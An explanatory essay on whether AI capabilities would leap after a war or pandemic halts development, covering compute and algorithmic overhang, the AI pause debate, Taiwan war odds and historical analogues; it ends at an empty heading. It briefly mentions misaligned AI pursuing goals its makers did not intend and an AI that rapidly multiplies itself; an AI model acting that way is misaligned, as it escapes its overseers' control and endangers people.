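# Would AI Capabilities Jump After a Catastrophe Halts Development? Algorithmic and Hardware Overhang After an Involuntary Pause

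## What an overhang is and what a catastrophe would change

An overhang is a supply of existing computing power or technical ideas that nobody has yet used to build or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. People worry about overhangs because they could make progress abrupt. A developer who suddenly gets hold of a large unused supply might make years of normal progress in a few months.

The worry is usually about a pause that governments or companies choose, but a catastrophe could also stop the work. Suppose that a war destroys the fabs, the factories that make advanced computer chips, and AI research stops for two years while researchers turn to more urgent things. When the work resumes, the first new models could be far better than the last ones before the war, about the same, or worse. A halt or sharp slowdown of this kind is an involuntary stall. AI has never gone through one,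 so all the evidence is indirect. People also use the same words for different things, which adds to the confusion.

### What AI development runs on

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI. Data are the text, images and other material from which a system learns. Algorithms are the methods by which it learns, including the source code and the structure of the model. Compute is processing power, supplied by specialised chips, often thousands of them in one data centre. Skilled people have to combine the three.

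All of this takes electricity and money. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, January 2026). Compute also makes up most of AI companies' spending, according to a February 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, chips process data and adjust a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights are the finished product, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. One training run needs far more compute than one answer. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), a post by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, guessed that OpenAI's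 GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics chips to train and about 8 to run. Sastry and colleagues point out that inference still uses most of the world's AI compute because so many people use the models.

The same paper contrasts compute with the other inputs. Chips are physical objects, and a handful of firms dominate several steps in making them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. The paper focuses on regulation, where the contrast matters because governments can count chips and withhold them. In a catastrophe, it matters because a bomb can destroy a fab, but a file with copies on three continents will probably survive.

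The compute stock is all the working AI chips in the world on a given date, and the compute flow is the new chips added each year. Analysts often measure both in H100-equivalents, which are multiples of the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip. The stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, and it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2025 alone, the stock tripled and new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

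When a stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old by the end. If the data centres were destroyed but the fabs survived, almost all of the stock would be lost. One more year of output at the 2025 pace would then replace about two-thirds of the stock that existed at the end of 2025, provided there were buildings and power for the new chips. If the fabs were destroyed instead, the world would keep its existing chips, but the stock would stop growing, whereas two more years of tripling would have made it nine times as large.

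Methods improve as well as chips. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given capability, so a method that gets the same result with a third of the compute has tripled it. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI explains that researchers often combine the two by multiplying them:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

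*Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from ordinary software, citing a US presidential advisory council. Computers solved a benchmark problem in production planning about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a further factor of about 43,000.

In the example of the war that destroys the fabs, suppose the largest training run before the war used 100 units of compute. If efficiency is measured relative to that date, the run's effective compute was also 100. Over the two years, a fifth of the chips fail and nobody can replace them, which leaves 80 units. If research stopped too, the first big run after the restart has an effective compute of 80, a little below the old record. But if a few researchers kept working on small machines and found methods three times as efficient,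 the same run has 80 × 3 = 240 units, or 2.4 times the record. Without the war, chips and efficiency might each have tripled every year, giving 900 × 9 = 8,100 units. Even the 240-unit run would therefore have only about a thirty-fourth of the effective compute developers would otherwise have had.

These numbers are invented, except for the tripling of chips, which uses the 2025 figure. The multiplication is also simplified, because it assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Epoch AI describes evidence that some methods save much more in large runs, so a threefold gain on a few surviving machines might be different at full scale.

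### Two meanings of "hardware overhang"

Stein-Perlman (2023) observed in *Taboo "compute overhang"* that researchers had no agreed definition of "compute overhang" or "hardware overhang". Stein-Perlman's friends gave different answers when asked what "hardware overhang" meant. Two of the meanings matter for a stall in AI development.

In the older kind of overhang, hardware is ahead of software. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) sets out an argument that Sandberg and Carl Shulman had just presented at a conference. If hardware is what holds back human-level AI, the first such system will take nearly all the computing power its builders can afford, leaving little for more copies. If the obstacle is instead finding the right algorithms, and this takes decades, chips will keep improving in the meantime. By the time somebody has the algorithms, the available machines will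 be far more powerful than one copy needs, and the builders can immediately run many copies, or faster or bigger versions. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that a late arrival of human-level AI would be more sudden than an early one.

People now mostly connect this idea with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, call it "computing overhang" and describe AIs spreading across cheap hardware until they outnumber humans. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* treats hardware as a potentially quick source of improvement once an AI reaches human level, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term in the same sense, as a situation where enough hardware for many powerful systems already exists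 when the software arrives.

One participant in the reading group questioned why so much hardware would be left over, since developers should already have been using plenty of it on the way to human-level AI if it was cheap and useful. That objection seems fair in normal times, but it has less force after a pandemic, when data centres could be idle because there is nobody to run them.

The newer meaning comes from the debate about pausing AI. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) illustrates the concern with a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban. When it ends, developers can train with much more compute than anyone could before, and capabilities grow extremely fast until they return to their earlier trend. In this version, developers need no new invention, because they already know how to train a larger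 model and lack only permission. AI Impacts therefore suggests measuring an overhang by how many orders of magnitude the training compute of the largest runs could quickly grow if developers wanted this and were free to do it.

Spare chips would therefore run many copies of a new system in Bostrom's sense of overhang, but train a bigger system in the sense used in the pause debate. Both senses require the supply of computing power to keep growing while AI development is stalled. Heninger allows that a war could cause this by halting a technology while its inputs keep improving. But a war that destroyed the fabs would also halt growth in the supply of computing power. Any hardware overhang, in the broad sense of available computing power not yet used for the AI systems it could support, would then have to come from surviving chips or later rebuilding.

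An algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that researchers have found but nobody has yet used in a large training run. The wiki entry *Computing Overhang* uses its title in a similar sense, for new algorithms that make far better use of existing computing power. The threefold gain in the war example was an algorithmic overhang, even though the number of working chips had fallen.

### Three things "a jump" can mean

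A restart jump is a sudden rise in capabilities, soon after work resumes, beyond those of the best model from before the stall. Catch-up growth is progress that is faster after the stall than before it. It is best judged over a few years, since any sudden rise looks fast over a single month. Full catch-up is a return to the level developers would have reached without the stall. Predictions of a "jump" often conflate these three. For example, Heninger's description of the worry about pauses includes both very fast growth and a return to trend.

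They can differ, as in this example with made-up scores. The best model scores 100 when the stall begins, and scores had been rising by 10 points a year. Work then stops for two years.

| Path | Year 0, work stops | Year 2, work resumes | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stall | 100 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Old pace resumes | 100 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
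| Restart jump, then slow growth | 100 | 100, then 112 within weeks | 117 | 122 | 127 | 132 |
| Catch-up growth that fades | 100 | 100 | 115 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Full catch-up without a restart jump | 100 | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 | 160 |

In the third row, developers put two years of stored-up ideas into their first large run and gain 12 points almost at once. A chip shortage then limits them to 5 points a year, and four years after the restart they are behind where the old pace would have taken them. Their progress would look like a leap in the first few weeks but a slow recovery by year 6. In the fourth row, there is no sudden jump. Growth is 50% faster than before the war for two years, then returns to normal, and the world stays 10 points short of the no-stall path.

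Full catch-up requires catch-up growth unless progress was going to slow down anyway, because developers can close the gap only by moving faster than they would have without the stall. It can happen without a restart jump, as in the last row.

AI Impacts describes the main uncertainty with two simplified models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers return to it once they are free to. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause sets capabilities back by its own length. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere between the two but doesn't specify where. It was considering restrictions on training, under which the machines and staff are still there when the restrictions end.

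### What different catastrophes would leave behind

After an involuntary stall they may not be. The table below separates four cases by what developers would have available when they restarted.

| Kind of stall | Chips | Factories | Weights | Methods | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs lost | The existing stock survives but wears out without replacements | Gone | Intact | Intact, and researchers can keep testing new ones | AI researchers mostly safe; some chip engineers dead |
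| Data centres lost | Mostly gone, except for chips in small sites, warehouses and shipments | Still working | Only copies kept elsewhere survive | Papers and code survive where copies exist; large tests are impossible at first | Mostly safe |
| Both lost | Scattered remnants | Gone | Only copies kept elsewhere survive | As above, but with few machines for tests and no new ones coming | Many probably dead or busy with survival |
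| Machines intact, staff lost, as in a pandemic | Intact, though perhaps idle | Standing, but short of operators | Intact | Written methods survive; unwritten know-how may not | Many dead, ill or needed elsewhere |

The war in the opening case belongs in the first row, but it also stopped research even though most of the researchers were alive. This matters a good deal for algorithmic overhang. People who still have working machines may keep finding better methods during the stall, but not if they are all repairing water systems.

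Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database gives a sense of scale for the second row. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so a war could remove a large part of the stock by hitting fairly few places. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute from cloud companies. A developer could therefore keep its staff and weights through a disaster and still need to find a cloud company with working chips.

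Partial losses will be more common than clean ones. A war that destroyed the fabs would presumably damage some nearby data centres too, and a bad enough pandemic could leave too few people to run the electricity grid, making the intact machines in the last row unusable until someone restored power.

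## The argument about deliberate pauses, applied to a stall nobody chose

People who oppose pausing AI often argue that a pause would create an overhang and so end in a leap. The argument needs roughly four premises:

1. The inputs to AI, especially computing power, keep growing during the pause.
2. The restriction ends suddenly.
3. Developers can use the accumulated inputs almost at once.
4. Fast progress after the pause is more dangerous than the same progress spread over a longer period.

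AI capabilities would leap if inputs kept growing during a pause, the pause ended suddenly, and developers quickly used what had accumulated. The argument against deliberate pauses adds the premise that such a leap would be dangerous, and so advises against pausing. Nobody decides whether to have a pandemic, so for an involuntary stall the forecast of a leap matters more than the advice.

### The case against pausing

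Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a short version of the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He wrote that a slow takeoff would be easier to make safe than a fast one. Takeoff is the change from the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI generally smarter than humans, to much more powerful systems. Altman also thought that takeoff would probably be slower if AGI came soon, because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

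Readers disagreed about what this meant in a LessWrong discussion, *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*. One objected that if AGI came very soon, developers could still use much more compute, so the overhang would be large. Another took Altman to mean that if work on AGI stopped for ten years, hardware would improve enough for the eventual system to run on a small cluster or even a laptop. A reader replied that AGI might arrive ten years from now because developers needed ten years of work, or because they stopped for ten years and then built it almost immediately. Only the second case resembles a pause or a catastrophe.

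Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) sets out the argument much more fully. Belrose expects any realistic pause to leave hardware research alone, because so many industries use the same chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computing power a dollar bought in graphics chips doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Existing models would also improve during the pause, since cheaper computing lets them try out more ideas and check their own work.

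Belrose also thinks the pause would probably end abruptly. Countries outside it would catch up, and the countries inside it would come under pressure to drop it quickly. A gradual ending would help, but even then the hardware that developers could legally use would improve faster than it would have without a pause. Belrose worries that developers would have little time to study one system and correct its faults before a much stronger one arrived. In Belrose's view, almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) comes from fast takeoffs of this kind.

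A 16-fold increase in ten years is modest. It works out at about 32% a year, whereas the world's stock of AI compute has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, a rate that would produce a 16-fold increase in about two years and four months. Better value for money can explain only a small part of that recent growth. Most of the rest presumably comes from companies spending more on chips, which they might not keep doing during a pause.

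Some opponents of a pause add that better algorithms would accumulate alongside the chips. In the extreme case, anyone could run a dangerous model on a home computer by the time the pause ended. This worry makes most sense if governments cap only the largest training runs, because chip companies and researchers working on smaller models could then continue much as before.

### What the critics dispute

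Some critics doubt that the inputs would grow so fast. If AI companies could not train bigger models, they would order fewer chips, chipmakers would spend less on new designs and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Defenders of the argument reply that chipmakers have other customers, including gamers, and that people would keep using existing AI models. Inference already uses most of the world's AI compute, which supports the claim that chip sales would continue. But for the stock to keep more than tripling every year, investors would probably have to expect better models.

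Others question the assumption that a pause would end suddenly. A commenter on Belrose's essay agreed that a fast takeoff would be more likely if governments stopped development temporarily and then removed every limit, but denied that this was the proposal. Robert Wiblin reports that the philosopher Toby Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development restarts automatically, whereas under a moratorium society has to decide to restart it. AI Impacts thinks that a cap on training compute could plausibly disappear overnight, for example if it expired, a court struck it down or a government became alarmed by a rival's progress. It advises planning from the start for how the cap will end, perhaps with a ceiling that rises gradually.

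Even with the chips and no restrictions, developers might not be able to use everything at once. AI Impacts points out that developers learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 operations would go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier, though AI Impacts does not know how much better. AI progress also leads to more progress, because better models bring in revenue, investment, skilled staff and useful data, and help with research. A paused developer misses much of this, so AI Impacts considers full catch-up less realistic than a simple return to the old curve would suggest. It also doubts that history offers a close precedent, although Heninger has looked for one.

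How much harm an overhang does also depends on how fast developers use it up. Suppose they would normally need two years to get from nearly dangerous models to dangerous ones. If they still need two years after a pause, safety researchers have lost no time with the nearly dangerous models and have gained the length of the pause. If the stored-up chips let developers make the same progress in six months, safety researchers lose eighteen months of the most useful kind of study. Critics of the overhang argument think such a large speedup is unlikely because several of the steps have to happen in order.

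Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a different objection in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They dispute that using up hardware as it arrives would keep progress gradual, because they think intelligence probably has thresholds. Humans developed from ape-like ancestors gradually by human standards, but still too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand smarter AIs run at great speed. They see a lot of room for efficiency gains, since a human runs on about 100 watts and a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city. They also point out that the chips used to train a model can run many copies of it once training ends.

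The comparison with evolution is loose. Belrose points to contrary evidence from neural networks, whose performance improves as a power law in training compute, so each further gain takes much more compute than the last. But the objection still matters for an involuntary stall. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about thresholds, AI could leap ahead after a war even if no chips or ideas had piled up, because the first slightly better model might cross one.

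Altman's critics also note that he later set out to build far more chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* compares these plans with the 2023 post, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the overhang argument was an excuse. It seems odd to fear a glut of computing power and then help to create one. This is a reason to doubt Altman's motives, but not the four premises.

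### When compute becomes scarcer

The most important point for a catastrophe comes briefly near the end of the AI Impacts post, which says the usual claim that slowing AI creates an overhang is far too strong. The post says the claim clearly does not apply to two kinds of slowdown, making compute more expensive and slowing the spread of ideas.

The post does not explain why, but the logic for compute is fairly clear. A legal cap on training forbids larger runs that developers could afford, so unused capacity builds up. If chips become more expensive instead, developers keep using as many as they can afford, and when prices later fall, they expand as fast as the prices allow. They could leap ahead only if chips suddenly became cheap.

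AI Impacts was writing about policy, but a war that destroyed the fabs would act like a very steep tax on compute. The surviving chips would become more valuable every month, and people would find uses for all of them. The premise that inputs keep growing would then be false for hardware.

If the war destroyed data centres but spared the fabs, developers might see rapid growth as new chips arrived. Much of that growth would be recovery, though, and they would pass the pre-war record only after replacing a good part of what they had lost or finding better methods.

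A severe pandemic could have the opposite effect on prices. If it killed or scattered the people who build and use AI systems, demand for computing might fall faster than supply. Data centres would stand idle, while the fabs might keep producing a little. At the 2025 pace, a stock of 100 units would gain 200 in a year. If illness cut the fabs' output to a quarter of that, the stock would still reach 150, before subtracting any chips that failed. A developer who got its staff back and had electricity could then train with perhaps one and a half times its earlier compute. AI Impacts' exception would not apply in this case. Of the catastrophes considered so far, this one looks most like a deliberate pause, though the overhang would be small compared with those that worry Belrose.

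Developers use only part of the chip stock for their largest training runs. A government at war could move chips from chatbots and online shops to one big project, so the largest run could grow even as the total number of chips shrank. This would not strictly be a hardware overhang, since customers were using those chips before the war, but it could produce the same sort of jump in capabilities.

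Ideas might accumulate even if chips did not. The 2025 treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen threefold a year. It also cites an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The proposal treats such breakthroughs as a serious threat to any limit on hardware because they might come with little warning.

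Researchers could look for better algorithms during a stall, on paper or on the machines that survived. But they achieved the threefold rate of improvement in years when they had more and more compute for testing ideas, and they probably couldn't match it with a few damaged data centres. AI Impacts also doubts that developers who stopped building bigger models would find better methods much faster, partly because some improvements appear or pay off only at large scale. However, the treaty proposal warns that AI able to automate much of AI research could find efficient algorithms fast enough to offset limits on hardware. Such AI might continue this research during a pandemic that kept human researchers at home, as long as someone kept it running.

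So algorithms are the more likely source of a jump if the chip fabs are gone, and hardware could add to it if the machines have only been idle.

### How a stall would end

A deliberate pause can end suddenly when a ban is repealed, but after a catastrophe developers would get their inputs back gradually, as engineers repaired power lines, rebuilt factories and trained new staff. Different regions would also recover at different times. The premise of a sudden ending is therefore much weaker after a catastrophe, at least for physical damage.

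Some of the restrictions that come with a catastrophe, however, can end in a day. A government can lift a quarantine or cancel an order that reserved electricity for hospitals, and a navy can end a blockade. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online post, discusses a case in which China blockades Taiwan or seizes outlying islands to extract concessions without invading. The factories of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would survive and become leverage in negotiations. As part of a settlement, the United States might loosen its export controls or even give China access to TSMC's technology. Chinese developers could then gain a large new supply of chips within months of the settlement.

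Chips would pile up during such a blockade only if the fabs kept working while exports stopped, which could happen for a short time. But Taiwan imports the machines and many of the supplies that chipmaking needs, so a long blockade would probably stop production too, leaving no stockpile to release.

Secrecy could also end suddenly. If two governments each ran a hidden AI project during a war, neither would learn from the other, and AI Impacts' exception for ideas that spread slowly would apply. If spies or a peace agreement later gave one project both sets of methods, it might improve quickly. No one seems to have studied how likely this is.

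An involuntary stall also changes the obstacles to using the accumulated inputs. After a long deliberate pause, a developer would have far more compute than it had ever used and no experience with training runs of intermediate size. After the loss of the fabs, the first big run would probably be no larger than runs the developer had already completed, so its staff could follow the old recipe if they were still alive and working together. Restarting would be easier for them than after a deliberate pause, but they would gain less by doing it quickly.

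Funding is harder to predict. The feedback loops that AI Impacts describes would run in reverse for a while, because fewer customers would bring in less revenue and investors would have other uses for their remaining money. A private company might take years to rebuild its budget, but a frightened government might fund development without waiting for customers to return.

### War over Taiwan

Because chipmaking is concentrated in Taiwan, a war there is the most concrete example of an involuntary stall, and people regularly publish odds of one. The table gives prices from Manifold and Polymarket, two sites where traders bet on future events. The Manifold prices come from the Taiwan post. The April Polymarket price comes from Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026), and the May prices come from Polymarket's *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027?* and *Will China invade Taiwan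 by December 31, 2027?*.

| Market | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, undated | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% |
| Manifold, undated | Invasion before 2030 | 37% |
| Polymarket, April 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2026 | 9% |
| Polymarket, May 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2026 | 7% |
| Polymarket, May 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 18% |

Together, the two May prices imply about a 12% chance of an invasion in 2027 if none happens in 2026. This estimate is rough. Traders had bet about $23 million on the 2026 question and less than $600,000 on the 2027 one, so a few people could more easily move the later price.

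Experts quoted in spring 2026 sounded calmer. Project Muninn reports that a US intelligence assessment in March found that China had no fixed timetable for an invasion and preferred to achieve unification by other means. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* quotes the Economist Intelligence Unit, which thought in May that a deliberate invasion was unlikely, mostly because the United States might intervene. It also quotes Amanda Hsiao, who argued in March that China's leaders had effectively ruled out an invasion for at least two years by purging so many senior officers.

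These figures don't measure the probability of a stall in AI. Polymarket would count an attempt to take one small inhabited island, which might leave every fab running. A blockade that cut off chip exports might not count. The Taiwan post also says that the Manifold prices probably leave out blockades, and cites other markets with higher odds of a limited conflict. Its writer, who claims no expertise on China, thought 22% by the end of 2027 was a bit high. Still, even a few per cent a year is too much to ignore, and the post criticizes published AI forecasts for often doing so. When they include a war over Taiwan, they tend to assume that AI causes it.

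The post focuses more on a war that starts for other reasons, before leaders on either side take AGI seriously. In its forecast, such a war would slow AI almost everywhere by cutting off chips, and the estimates it cites of the damage range from 20 months to perhaps 15 years. It leaves open who would end up ahead. The United States depends heavily on Taiwan but would keep TSMC's plant in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. China would probably keep its own, less advanced fabs and lose most of its access to foreign chips.

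If the leaders began to care about AGI during the war, the post predicts attacks on fabs and data centres, secret government programmes and very little room for safety research. It adds that the two countries might sabotage each other so thoroughly that AGI came much later. One commenter predicted that the US government would merge the leading AI companies after an invasion, and worried that the loss of chips might leave the two countries about level, so that neither dared to slow down.

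A merger could allow a larger training run after a restart than any before it. If four companies had 20 units of compute each and a war destroyed half of it, together they would have 40 units left, twice what any one of them had before. If the government could link the machines, and if each company had previously trained with everything it owned, the merged project could double the size of the largest run with no new chips. It could also combine methods that the companies had kept from each other. This is a plausible way for capabilities to jump even as the industry shrinks, but it would happen only once. After that, the project would have to wait for fabs to make more chips.

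### Whether survivors would rush

Hardly anyone has written about AI development after a catastrophe. The direct discussions are mostly forum posts and their comments, and they are mostly about war.

Those who have considered a nuclear war disagree about whether the survivors would rush to build powerful AI. Some expect a rush because the war would leave many people alive and most technical knowledge intact, but make the surviving powers more hostile and more afraid of each other. Those powers would have strong reasons to build powerful AI first and little patience for caution. Others think that people who had just lived through a technological disaster might try hard to avoid the next one. Those who predict a rush concede that this is plausible if the catastrophe looked like an accident, though less so after a deliberate war. They also see some chance that the survivors would create a genuine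 world government to stop it happening again. Neither side claims much confidence or offers evidence beyond general ideas about how frightened people and states behave.

The distinction between accidents and attacks seems sensible. A country that lost a war to an enemy with better AI would probably want better AI, while one that had suffered a laboratory leak might turn against risky research of every kind. But if the fabs were gone, even a determined government could not order new chips, though it could redirect the ones it had and pay people to look for better algorithms. The countries left with the most people and money might also be ones that had stayed out of the war and owned few AI chips to begin with.

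A rush would make the premise about danger more plausible than it is for a deliberate pause. Belrose worries that developers need time to study each system before building the next. A secret wartime project would be a poor place to do that, and some of the people who knew how to check the systems might be dead. But if the survivors were cautious, they might restrict AI themselves. The involuntary stall would then become a deliberate pause, and chips could accumulate once the fabs were working again.

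Almost nobody has written about how a pandemic would affect AI development. Those who mention it usually say it would cause delay because researchers would die, investment would fall and supply chains would break down. They rarely ask what would happen when work resumed. Yet a pandemic might eventually increase the demand for AI. Employers would pay well for software that could do the jobs of workers who were dead or ill, and governments would want AI for medical research. If so, idle data centres might be back in use long before universities and AI companies had replaced the people they had lost.

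## Historical evidence: technologies that were interrupted and resumed

If stalled technologies tend to leap ahead when work resumes, history should contain examples. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for them and found no good examples and one partial match.

### Heninger's search

Heninger used two collections of data, which together provided several hundred graphs. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which record a product's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' Discontinuous Progress Investigation has 21 case studies, mostly of record performances such as the largest ship or the fastest aircraft.

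Heninger first looked for graphs that showed a clear upward trend, then a pause, then growth fast enough to return to the trend. Such a graph counted as an overhang if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause and if better inputs, such as better engines for a vehicle, had driven the later growth. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later legalised.

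Only one graph showed an outside interruption followed by faster growth. Many others showed pauses followed by growth at the same or a slower rate. Jumps more often followed accelerating growth than a standstill.

This evidence is useful but fairly weak. Heninger does not say how many of the graphs contain a pause with an outside cause. One case of catch-up among fifty such pauses would suggest that catch-up is rare, but one among three would mean very little. Grace (2020), describing the AI Impacts case studies, also calls much of their data at least somewhat unreliable, but expects the broad outlines to be correct.

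### The land speed record

The partial match is the land speed record. Drivers broke it often between the world wars. John Cobb set the last of these records in August 1939, days before the Second World War began, and the war then moved engineers and factories to other work. Cobb raised the record in 1947 with the same type of engine. It then stood for 16 years, until Craig Breedlove averaged more than 407 miles per hour (mph) in a jet-powered car (Michigan Public, 2024).

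| Date | Engine | Record (mph) | Average gain per year since the previous row (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1922 | Piston | 134 | – |
| August 1939 | Piston | 368 | 13.6 |
| September 1947 | Piston | 394 | 3.3 |
| August 1963 | Jet | 407 | 0.8 |
| November 1965 | Jet | 601 | 85 |
| October 1970 | Rocket | 622 | 4.4 |
| October 1983 | Jet | 633 | 0.9 |
| October 1997 | Jet | 763 | 9.2 |

The jet engine was the better input. Air forces kept paying for faster aircraft while the land speed record went unbroken. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports that the air speed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year before a British jet's record in 1956 and 129 mph a year afterwards. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. Breedlove then put an engine from a military fighter into a car, and rivals soon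 built their own jet cars.

Breedlove had a jet engine but could not use all of its power. His first attempt, in 1962, failed because the car handled badly, and it needed a stabiliser and a steerable front wheel before it could break the record. He said the tyres tended to skim on a film of air above about 375 mph. The first jet record was therefore only 13 mph faster than Cobb's. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* dates the change in the rate of progress to the second jet car, in 1964, when it rose from 1.8 to 164 mph a year.

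When racing resumed, the 1947 gain equaled only about two years of pre-war progress. Catch-up growth started more than 15 years later and lasted about two years, but the record never fully returned to its pre-war trend. At the 1922–39 pace, it would have reached about 725 mph by late 1965, a speed nobody reached until 1997.

Heninger also points out that land speed records had little strategic or economic value, so few people spent much on them. If more had been at stake, somebody would probably have built a jet car sooner and progress would have been smoother. AI is different, because a government at war would be more likely to move engineers into it than out of it. The Second World War also left American engine makers with intact factories and a customer who wanted better engines. The land speed record is therefore a better parallel for a pandemic than for a war that destroys the fabs,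 provided that some other industry keeps paying for better chips while the pandemic stops AI research.

### Weaker candidates

The graph closest to the shape Heninger was looking for shows the performance of optical fibre, measured as bandwidth multiplied by distance. Progress paused, then quickly returned to its earlier trend. Most new generations of fibre needed one significant change in design, but the fourth needed three that worked together, so it arrived late and brought a bigger gain. Particle accelerators also had slow and fast periods, as physicists got all they could from one design and moved on to another. Heninger rejected both cases because the delays came from the technology itself, not from an outside interruption.

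Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, was a real interruption imposed from outside the industry. American manufacturing improved during those years and producers in other countries kept working, so alcohol might have become much cheaper once the ban ended. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden drop in cost, although habits and taxes could also explain the decline.

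A commenter on the survey suggested a case that Heninger had missed, the navies of the 1920s and 1930s. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers stopped building new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) explains that they could then replace old battleships only with ships of up to 35,000 tons, carrying guns of up to 16 inches. Aircraft improved greatly in the meantime. The commenter counted seven American fleet carriers and one small escort carrier at the start of the Second World War. Counting each escort carrier as 0.3 of a fleet carrier, the commenter put the total at 7.3 then and 61.2 by 1945, more than eight times as many.

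Heninger then looked at figures for naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011, which seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. Naval Gazing convinced Heninger that the figures were untrustworthy, since some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. It also argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that without the war it would not have had such a fleet in 1945, even if there had never been a treaty.

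The size of a navy mostly reflects how much a country is willing to spend on it. The limits also did not end all at once. Naval Gazing (2019) reports that the powers eventually abandoned the caps on total tonnage but agreed to new limits on guns and cruisers. The navies therefore seem to be poor evidence of an overhang, though they show how fast a rich country with intact shipyards can build in wartime.

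### Why overhangs might be rare

Heninger suggests three reasons why so few technologies show an overhang, and calls this part of the survey more speculative.

The first reason to expect a smooth restart applies only to legal bans. Governments find it easier to impose restrictions than to repeal them, and a coalition strong enough to win a temporary ban can often extend it. Even when a ban ends, some of the rules tend to remain. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines the following year, and regulation is still tighter than it was before 1974. If restrictions rarely disappear, developers rarely get to use everything that accumulated during the ban. This argument doesn't carry over to an involuntary stall, such as one caused by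 a pandemic, because no coalition is lobbying to extend it.

Heninger also thinks that a ban destroys the hype that new technologies depend on. Investors and students conclude that the technology has no future and go elsewhere. Investors might return quickly once the ban ended, but skilled workers would take longer. Only part of this applies to a war. People would not conclude from a war that AI had no future, and might conclude the opposite. But some researchers would have died, and others might not return after years in other jobs, just as after a ban.

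The third explanation carries over to AI almost entirely. It is the doubt that an input would keep improving at the same pace after losing one of its major customers. Jet engines did not depend on racing drivers, who bought hardly any, but AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only one for Google's tensor processing units.

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objected that most technologies are held back by the difficulty of the research itself, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. If so, hundreds of graphs about other technologies are a poor guide to AI. The objection is reasonable, at least if chip factories keep running during the pause.

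Heninger's final comparison is with nuclear power. American reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules drove construction costs up. Supporters of nuclear power argue that lighter regulation could cut costs tenfold, to about their 1960s level, but they do not predict the millionfold cut that a return to the old trend would imply. Another commenter replied that engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built, which sounds like an overhang. But this commenter still expected growth to be slow at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, and faster later. AI could recover in the same way after a long stall, with good designs available but too few people and factories to use them at first.

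### Bombed laboratories and bombed cities

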